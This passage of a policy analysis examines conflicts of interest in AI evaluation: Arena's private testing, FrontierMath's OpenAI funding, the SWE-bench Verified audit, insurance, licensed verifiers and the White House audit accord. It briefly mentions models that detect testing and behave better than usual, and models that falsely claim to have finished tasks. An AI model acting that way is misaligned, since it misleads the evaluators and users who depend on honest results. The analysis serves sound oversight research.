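This is training to the test, which raises a developer's score without a matching improvement in general ability. Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, scores ArenaHard. The gain on the live ranking could therefore be smaller, although ArenaHard results usually track that ranking closely. The researchers also trained only one model on each mixture.

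Arena can also influence its ranking by retiring models. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while its official list of retired models named only 47. In their simulation of four models, users' requests gradually changed, and retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. An owner can therefore affect a ranking without altering any votes, and may do so unintentionally.

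### Arena's new rules and its customers

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of unreleased versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many versions as its system had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model that developers tested before release has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the public version. Developers cannot stop the testing of a public model once it begins, and Arena keeps a public list of retired models. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw any they choose. Arena also gives them the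 conversations from these tests. The new rules should remove most of the score inflation caused by noise, but a developer that runs many trials still learns more about the voters than one that runs a single trial.

Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. It began selling a service called AI Evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. According to the research firm Sacra, customers pay based on how many contests, votes and prompts they use. A strict limit on private testing might therefore reduce Arena's sales.

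In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round.

With the funding, Arena also announced a ranking of how well models are aligned with what people want. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that the ranking measures whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list. Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to test whether AI is safe in actual use, and that it was starting to take on this role. In that role, it would judge the safety of its own customers' products, as a certifier does. Arena publishes its ranking code and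 some of its data, so outsiders can check part of its work.

### FrontierMath and the client that owned the questions

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it kept secret so that AI models could not learn the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and owned the problems, but Epoch AI disclosed the funding only on the day of the o3 announcement, and did not say then who owned the problems or had access to them.

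The mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had promised to keep them confidential. Most believed only Epoch AI would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said Epoch AI's contract had limited what it could disclose. He acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said it had verbally agreed not to train on them.

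There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, and one of its researchers said that the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development. But outsiders couldn't check, and a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by seeing which kinds of problem its model fails and collecting more training data of that kind.

The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test. He planned to use a holdout set, a group of problems reserved for checking. Besiroglu had described this set as unseen by OpenAI, but it was unfinished, and OpenAI was to receive its 50 questions without the solutions. Withholding only the solutions is weaker protection than withholding the questions too, because a company with enough money could hire mathematicians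 to solve them.

When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent of the problems. OpenAI's figure may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version and probably more computing power, and the problem set had changed. The difference between the results shows how much a score can depend on choices the developer makes when testing its own model.

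In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Public disclosure lets readers discount a sponsor's score, but the sponsor keeps its advantage.

### SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned

OpenAI behaved quite differently with SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI models can fix faults in real software. Each problem comes from one of 12 public projects written in Python. The model gets a description of the fault and the code as it was before a human programmer fixed it. It succeeds if its fix passes automatic tests that it can't see.

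In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench, with three engineers checking each problem. OpenAI kept 500 of them as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. For more than a year, AI developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released new models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. For example, some tests required a particular function name that was not in the problem description, and others checked for features the model had not been asked to build.

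About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent. The remaining differences between leading models therefore meant very little.

OpenAI also had its GPT-5 model question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check whether they had been trained on the problems. Each could reproduce details of some official fixes or problem descriptions. Developers can train to the test by accident, because they train on public code and these problems and their solutions were public. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

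OpenAI's case shows that a company does not always defend a test it helped create. But OpenAI had less reason to defend its test because it earned its money elsewhere, as Adobe did when it gave up control of PDF, and because its competitor Anthropic held the top score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that test too and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken. Even a large developer that wants an accurate test can have trouble finding one.

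### Private tests and FrontierCode

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret helps stop developers from training their models to the test, but less so if the benchmark's owner also does business with those developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* discusses the risks of private evaluators, which hide some or all of their testing process. One of its examples is the privately curated ranking run by Scale AI, which also sells training data to AI developers. Such a company could, even unintentionally, sell its clients data that resembles its secret test, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the clients' models had really improved.

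Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, owns a newer benchmark called FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) explains that it measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, not just whether the code works. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with grading criteria that the maintainers write. The criteria cover things that ordinary tests miss, such as style and the project's conventions.

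The maintainers' role limits Cognition's control over what counts as good code, but Cognition still chooses the projects and tasks. It could favour those that suit its own products or give its engineers an early look at the hidden tests, though there is no sign that it has done either. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, already includes the current version, FrontierCode 2.0, among the nine tests in its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A seller's own test can therefore become part of a ranking that buyers regard as independent.

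### What carries over to a safety mark

Training to the test could do more harm under a safety mark than on a chatbot ranking. A developer that knows which attacks a certifier uses can block those and leave the model vulnerable to similar ones, and users will trust a protection that doesn't exist. AIUC adds new attacks to AIUC-1's tests each quarter, which should help. But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and new attacks alone would not prevent that.

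A safety test also covers only some of the behaviours that matter. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which evaluated 24 models in 904 scenarios, found that a single general factor explained much of the variation across behaviours, from honesty to accepting correction. A model's results on some behaviours may therefore roughly predict its results on others. These predictions would probably become less reliable if developers trained their models only for the behaviours on the test.

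When a benchmark has a pass mark, selective publication mainly helps agents whose true performance falls just short of it. Suppose an agent must resist at least 980 of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks to pass. An agent with a true rate of 97.5 percent has about an 18 percent chance of passing by luck. If its developer can privately test five equally good versions and submit whichever passes, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. An agent that resists only 95 percent of attacks would still have almost no chance. A certifier could limit the benefit of private retries by recording every attempt.

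Privileged access is harder to avoid, because a certifier that wants a fault fixed has to tell the developer what went wrong. It could explain failures on one set of attacks and keep another set for the final decision, much as Epoch AI planned to do with its holdout problems. The certifier's owner would have to keep the second set from its best clients, including any that helped write the standard.

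Arena never has to refuse a customer, because its ranking has no pass or fail. But moving one model up moves another down, so Arena can't please all its customers at once, and a developer whose model drops has a reason to investigate. Cohere did so after noticing that Arena seldom showed its model. A certifier that passes everyone gives no client such a reason, so its leniency would probably be harder to discover than favouritism in a ranking.

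A benchmark's owner also promises much less than a certifier does. Arena ranks chatbots by which answers people preferred, so someone harmed by a top-ranked model would have a weaker claim against Arena than a shopper who relied on a seal of approval would have against its issuer. The threat of lawsuits might make the owner of a safety mark more careful than these benchmark owners have been.

Benchmarks are also easy to replace. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that had become too easy from its index, added two new tests and gave more weight to private questions. Its methodology page now lists 14 retired tests, including a version of FrontierCode that was only a few months old. Readers could use the new index immediately and for free. By contrast, lock-in could let the owner of a dominant safety mark keep collecting fees long after its test had stopped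 being useful.

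## Insurance, licensed certifiers and other remedies

Customers locked into a safety mark need some protection if its owner is careless. The remedies under discussion in 2026 would make lax certifiers lose more money, require certifiers to be licensed, or have someone else check their work. Insurance is the oldest of these ideas, since UL began by testing equipment for fire insurers.

### Paying claims and earning commission

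A certifier that insured the products it passed would pay for its own mistakes, but one that earns commission on other companies' policies, as AIUC reportedly does, pays for only a small part of its mistakes. Suppose a developer pays an insurer a premium of 100 to cover a risky agent whose expected claims are 120. The insurer pays a commission of 15 to the firm that certified the agent and arranged the policy, so the insurer expects to lose 35 (100 − 15 − 120). If the certifier takes a 10 percent share of the insurer's profit or loss, it expects to lose 3.5 of its commission and keep 11.5. If it insured the agent itself, it would pay no commission but would expect to lose 20 (100 − 120).

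The incentive is worse if the certifier shares in profits but not in losses. Suppose the expected claims of 120 come from a 12 percent chance of a single claim for 1,000. In the other 88 percent of years, the carrier makes 85 and the certifier's share is 8.5, so the certifier earns about 22.5 a year on average. It would earn only 17.5 from a safer client that pays the same premium and reliably claims 60 a year. The certifier would therefore prefer the riskier client, on which the carrier loses heavily. Carriers can reduce this problem by calculating the share across all of a certifier's clients and carrying losses forward.

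A carrier can also stop accepting the certifier's clients. In the earlier example of AIUC's income, this threat did far more to keep the certifier strict than the commission did. Insurers do abandon whole categories of risk. In the mid-1980s, American insurers added a nearly complete pollution exclusion to their ordinary liability policies. Something similar may be happening with AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wave of standard policy wordings that exclude AI losses.

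But if insurers retreat from AI in general, careful certifiers suffer along with careless ones. The threat of withdrawal disciplines a certifier only if insurers would drop it and stay with its rivals, which requires knowing whose certified agents cause the most claims. Insurers have issued too few policies so far to tell.

### Whether insurers make their clients safer

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) argues that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. An insurer sees many claims, so it can learn which precautions work. It can then charge careful clients less, refuse clients that lack a basic safeguard, and require each client to pay part of any loss.

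Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). An insurer has little reason to pay for research into a safeguard because it can't stop its competitors from using the results. Clients may prefer an insurer that asks fewer questions. An insurer can also make a good profit from a dangerous activity if it predicts the losses accurately and charges enough.

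Evidence from underground fuel tanks gives Ben-Shahar and Logue some support. When Michigan closed a public fund that paid to clean up leaks, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, because owners closed or replaced bad tanks early.

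Tanks are a favourable case, though, because insurers can find out a tank's age and material and have years of records on similar tanks. Insurance against cyberattacks is probably a closer comparison for AI. Insurers had sold it for about two decades before heavy losses from ransomware, around 2020, led them to raise prices sharply and insist on precautions such as a second login step. If AI insurers behave the same way, they will demand serious safeguards only after some expensive failures.

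### What AI insurance would leave uncovered

CSIS treats missing data as the basic obstacle for insurers, who can't set a price without knowing how often losses occur and how large they are. It proposes an incident database at NIST, modelled on the system that collects safety reports from pilots. The database could also help researchers compare certified agents with uncertified ones if each entry recorded which certificates the agent held.

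Many AI agents run on the same few models, so they may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 25. If they fail only all at once, because of a fault in a shared model, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion.

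CSIS suggests a federal backstop, like the one for nuclear power, for losses too large for private insurers. American nuclear operators buy private insurance first, then share the cost of a larger accident through an industry pool, up to a legal limit. A backstop would make insurers more willing to cover AI, but would also give them less reason to prevent a disaster that somebody else would pay for.

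Liability insurance also protects outsiders only if the law makes the insured company compensate them. It is still unclear whether the law does so for harm from AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors of unpredictable legal claims and uncertainty about which laws apply to harm from chatbots. OpenAI faces a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If courts make developers pay in such cases, their insurers will have a reason to consider harm to people who never bought the product.

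### How licensed verifiers would work

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement called regulatory markets. A government chooses an outcome, such as a very low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It then licenses private regulators to work out how to achieve that outcome, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw their licences.

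Recent American bills and laws call these private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out the case for them, which is that agencies understand AI less well than developers do and fixed rules quickly go out of date. Specialised verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to keep their methods current. The nonprofit Fathom turned policy analyst Dean Ball's version of the idea into model legislation.

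Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that the IVO model keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. In practice, the tester would also set much of the standard. If a government asks for an "acceptable" risk of cyberattacks, the IVO still has to decide which attacks to try and how many an agent may fail, and much of the standard's strictness depends on those choices. An IVO would therefore own something quite similar to AIUC's standard, although it could lose its licence if it used the standard badly.

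### Paying verifiers to look for problems

*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models how governments might reward private regulators. In the model, developers and regulators gradually copy the strategies that have been most successful. Bova and colleagues found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can easily fail, because developers learn to behave safely only when their regulator is thorough. A thorough regulator therefore ends up with no unsafe developers to catch and earns no bounties.

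Under one proposal, called vigilant incentives, the government rewards a regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

In a simplified example, the bounty and the regular reward are both 50, and thorough testing costs 10. Developers are safe under a thorough verifier and unsafe under a lax one, and the government discovers half of the cases that lax verifiers miss.

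| Verifier | Income with a bounty | Income with vigilant incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | −10 | 40 |
| Lax | 0 | 25 |

Under vigilant incentives, thorough testing is more profitable than lax testing as long as the government discovers more than 20 percent of missed cases. If it discovers only 10 percent, the lax verifier earns 45, more than the thorough one. The government therefore needs some ability to test AI itself, although supporters of IVOs often assume it lacks this ability. Like reputation, the scheme would also work badly for rare disasters.

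Most current proposals pay verifiers differently. The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVO, which is another issuer-pays arrangement. The pollution audits in Gujarat and the emissions tests in New York suggest that such IVOs would be lenient, especially if several competed for the same developers. A licensing agency could address much of this problem by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

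### Compulsory insurance as the alternative

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would presumably still shop around for insurers, but an insurer that won clients by ignoring their risks would lose its own money when those clients caused harm, whereas a verifier that did the same would mainly risk its reputation and licence.

How much compulsory insurance helps depends on the size of the policy. Suppose a developer must carry $500 million of insurance and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. A safeguard that removed the risk would be worth $10 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the insurer, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on an expensive one. Compulsory insurance is therefore a stronger remedy for harms on the scale of ordinary lawsuits than for catastrophes.

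An insurance mandate also requires insurers willing to cover AI. If most insurers continue to exclude it, lawmakers would have to let developers operate uninsured, stop them from operating, or provide public insurance. Public insurance at a flat price could weaken the incentive to be careful, as Michigan's fund for leaking tanks apparently did.

### Bills and laws in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would have made the largest developers hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares this to an independent crash test in which the government decides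 how much risk is acceptable.

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original sponsors, has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her version with two new federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table adds the main state measures.

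| Measure | Who would do the testing | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Developers need approval before releasing advanced models | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Discussion draft |
| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five approved IVOs | A certificate helps a company in court | Law since spring 2026 |
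| California's SB 813 | Privately run bodies with state accreditation | A certificate would have shielded developers from lawsuits | Failed |

Virginia has also told a state commission to study IVOs. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act by early December, and the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three federal proposals with sponsors from both parties. Its government evaluators would not depend on fees from developers, but the government would have to recruit people who could earn far more at an AI company. Most of the draft's measures would not begin for 18 months.

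The two state schemes differ mainly in how much legal protection a certificate gives. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $10 million a year, and a $4 million safeguard would halve the harm. Without a shield, the safeguard saves the developer $5 million in lawsuit costs, so the developer adds it. If a lenient verifier grants complete protection without requiring the safeguard, adding it saves the developer nothing. A full shield, which SB 813 came close to offering, could therefore make a lax certificate worse than no certificate. Connecticut's version is safer in this respect because its certificate helps a company defend itself but leaves it partly exposed to lawsuits, though developers may be less eager to apply for it.

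Fathom leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and thinks competition suits the voluntary part better. If there were a single compulsory verifier, AI companies could not shop around for a lenient one, but the verifier would have the same power as a dominant standard owner, limited mainly by its government licence.

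### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies voluntarily agreed to outside audits in an accord with President Trump, signed by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it.

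The accord does not explain what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also sets no qualifications for auditors and no rules on conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different audits. One could hire a firm that had helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, one of AIUC's auditors, and would gain from rules that favoured established auditors, but her description of the gap is accurate.

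According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for the auditor to finish. Each is also to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired before the standards exist, and the developers will write those standards themselves.

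Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). An honest auditor could confirm this even if the controls are far too weak. The accord may help make audits honest if the companies choose good auditors, but it does nothing to make the companies' standards strict.

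Critics had asked for more in a letter to Senate leaders two weeks before the signing. The organisations, which included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, argued that the government should set binding standards and that audits should be compulsory and independent.

### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the AI industry. Developers know their models best, and together they could revise a standard much faster than Congress could revise a law. But like the members of any consortium, they might settle for requirements they all already meet, or choose ones that only smaller rivals would find expensive.

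American nuclear operators founded a body of this kind, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects and grades plants, and the operators' jointly owned insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Operators have good reason to want honest grades, because they share the cost of a very large accident and any serious one could turn the public against all of them. A federal regulator also inspects the plants. AI developers also share some reputational risk, but they compete much more directly for customers and don't pay for one another's accidents.

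Antitrust law is a further difficulty. If the largest developers agreed not to release models that failed a common test, a smaller developer could sue them for excluding it, and customers could complain that the agreement restricted supply. The agreement might well be lawful if the test clearly served safety, but settling that in court could take years. A body that met the conditions of the 2004 law on standards organisations would be easier to defend but would work more slowly. The White House accord raises the same issue on a smaller scale, since its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices.

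A government could reduce the danger by approving the body's standards itself or by having a public agency run the meetings. Either step would also give people who are neither developers nor their customers a way to object.

### Auditing the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, offers the most detailed plan for making outside audits trustworthy. Its eight principles concern the range of risks, coverage of the whole organisation, the level of assurance, access to information, continuous monitoring, independence, rigour and clear reporting. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute, to promote such audits.

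The plan grades audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. The first is the best current practice. At the second, a near-term goal for leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the whole company. The third and fourth are not feasible yet, and only the fourth can rule out serious deception by the developer. Ruling out deception matters because Federal Pacific deceived even UL, which was testing much simpler products.

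An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. If Tessel's certificate assumed a particular underlying model and Tessel replaced that model, the certificate would be invalid until somebody checked the new version. This would largely prevent developers from relaxing their safeguards between tests. It would be expensive for companies that change models every few weeks, unless most of the checking were automatic.

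Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move to or from a developer, to protect their independence. They also propose standard contract terms to make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay for their own audits, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government.

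Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some countries have barred its inspectors, so researchers can compare foreign auditors it could inspect with those it couldn't. Phillip Lamoreaux found in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) that auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious problems at their clients. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. This is fairly good evidence that inspecting auditors makes them stricter even when clients still choose and pay them.

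Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, suggests adding public registers of AI auditors, complaints procedures, peer review and published disciplinary decisions. It also suggests that auditors carry insurance against claims over bad work, if insurers are ready to offer it.

AVERI itself receives funding from AIUC and Fathom, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Two people from AIUC and one from UL Solutions also contributed to the plan, and both companies could sell more certificates if outside audits became normal. Still, several of the proposals would restrict AIUC, which now accredits its own auditors and would have to accept an outside body with power over them. The funding gives more reason to doubt the plan's urgency about expanding audits than to doubt its rules on independence.

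Better rules for auditors can't guarantee a good test. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An honest, independent auditor using an uninformative test may still give buyers false confidence.

### Which part of the problem each remedy reaches

| Remedy | Strictness of the standard | Honesty of the certifier | Adoption |
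|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier that pays claims | Helps for insured harms | Helps | Depends on buyers |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Helps up to the policy limit | Helps | Required by law |
| IVOs that developers choose and pay | Depends on the government's targets | Weak without government rechecks | Required by law or encouraged through legal benefits |
| White House accord | Little effect | Depends on the auditor | Six companies |
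| Industry standards body | Uncertain | Little effect | Potentially wide |
| Auditor of auditors | Helps if it approves the standards | Helps | Little effect |
| Random assignment and central payment | No direct effect | Helps | Little effect |

Honesty is the easiest of the three to improve, and the remedies for it have the best evidence, from Gujarat and from inspections of accountants. Strictness is harder to improve. When OSHA recognised rival laboratories, UL kept control of its standards. Handing a standard to a foundation would take that control away from a private owner, but a company that depends on income from certification is unlikely to do this voluntarily.

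In the earlier example of 100 makers of AI agents, a strict standard with 30 adopters and 80 percent honest certification reduced total harm by 12 percent. Perfect honesty would raise the reduction to 15 percent. A law requiring all 100 makers to adopt the standard would raise it to 40 percent, or to 25 percent if unwilling makers sought lenient certifiers and honest certification fell to 50 percent.

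A compulsory standard also gives every maker a reason to press for easier requirements. If they got it weakened until it cut a maker's harm by only a tenth instead of half, total harm would fall by 8 percent at the original level of honesty, a smaller reduction than under the voluntary standard. A law that makes a private standard compulsory therefore needs to specify who must approve a change that loosens it.
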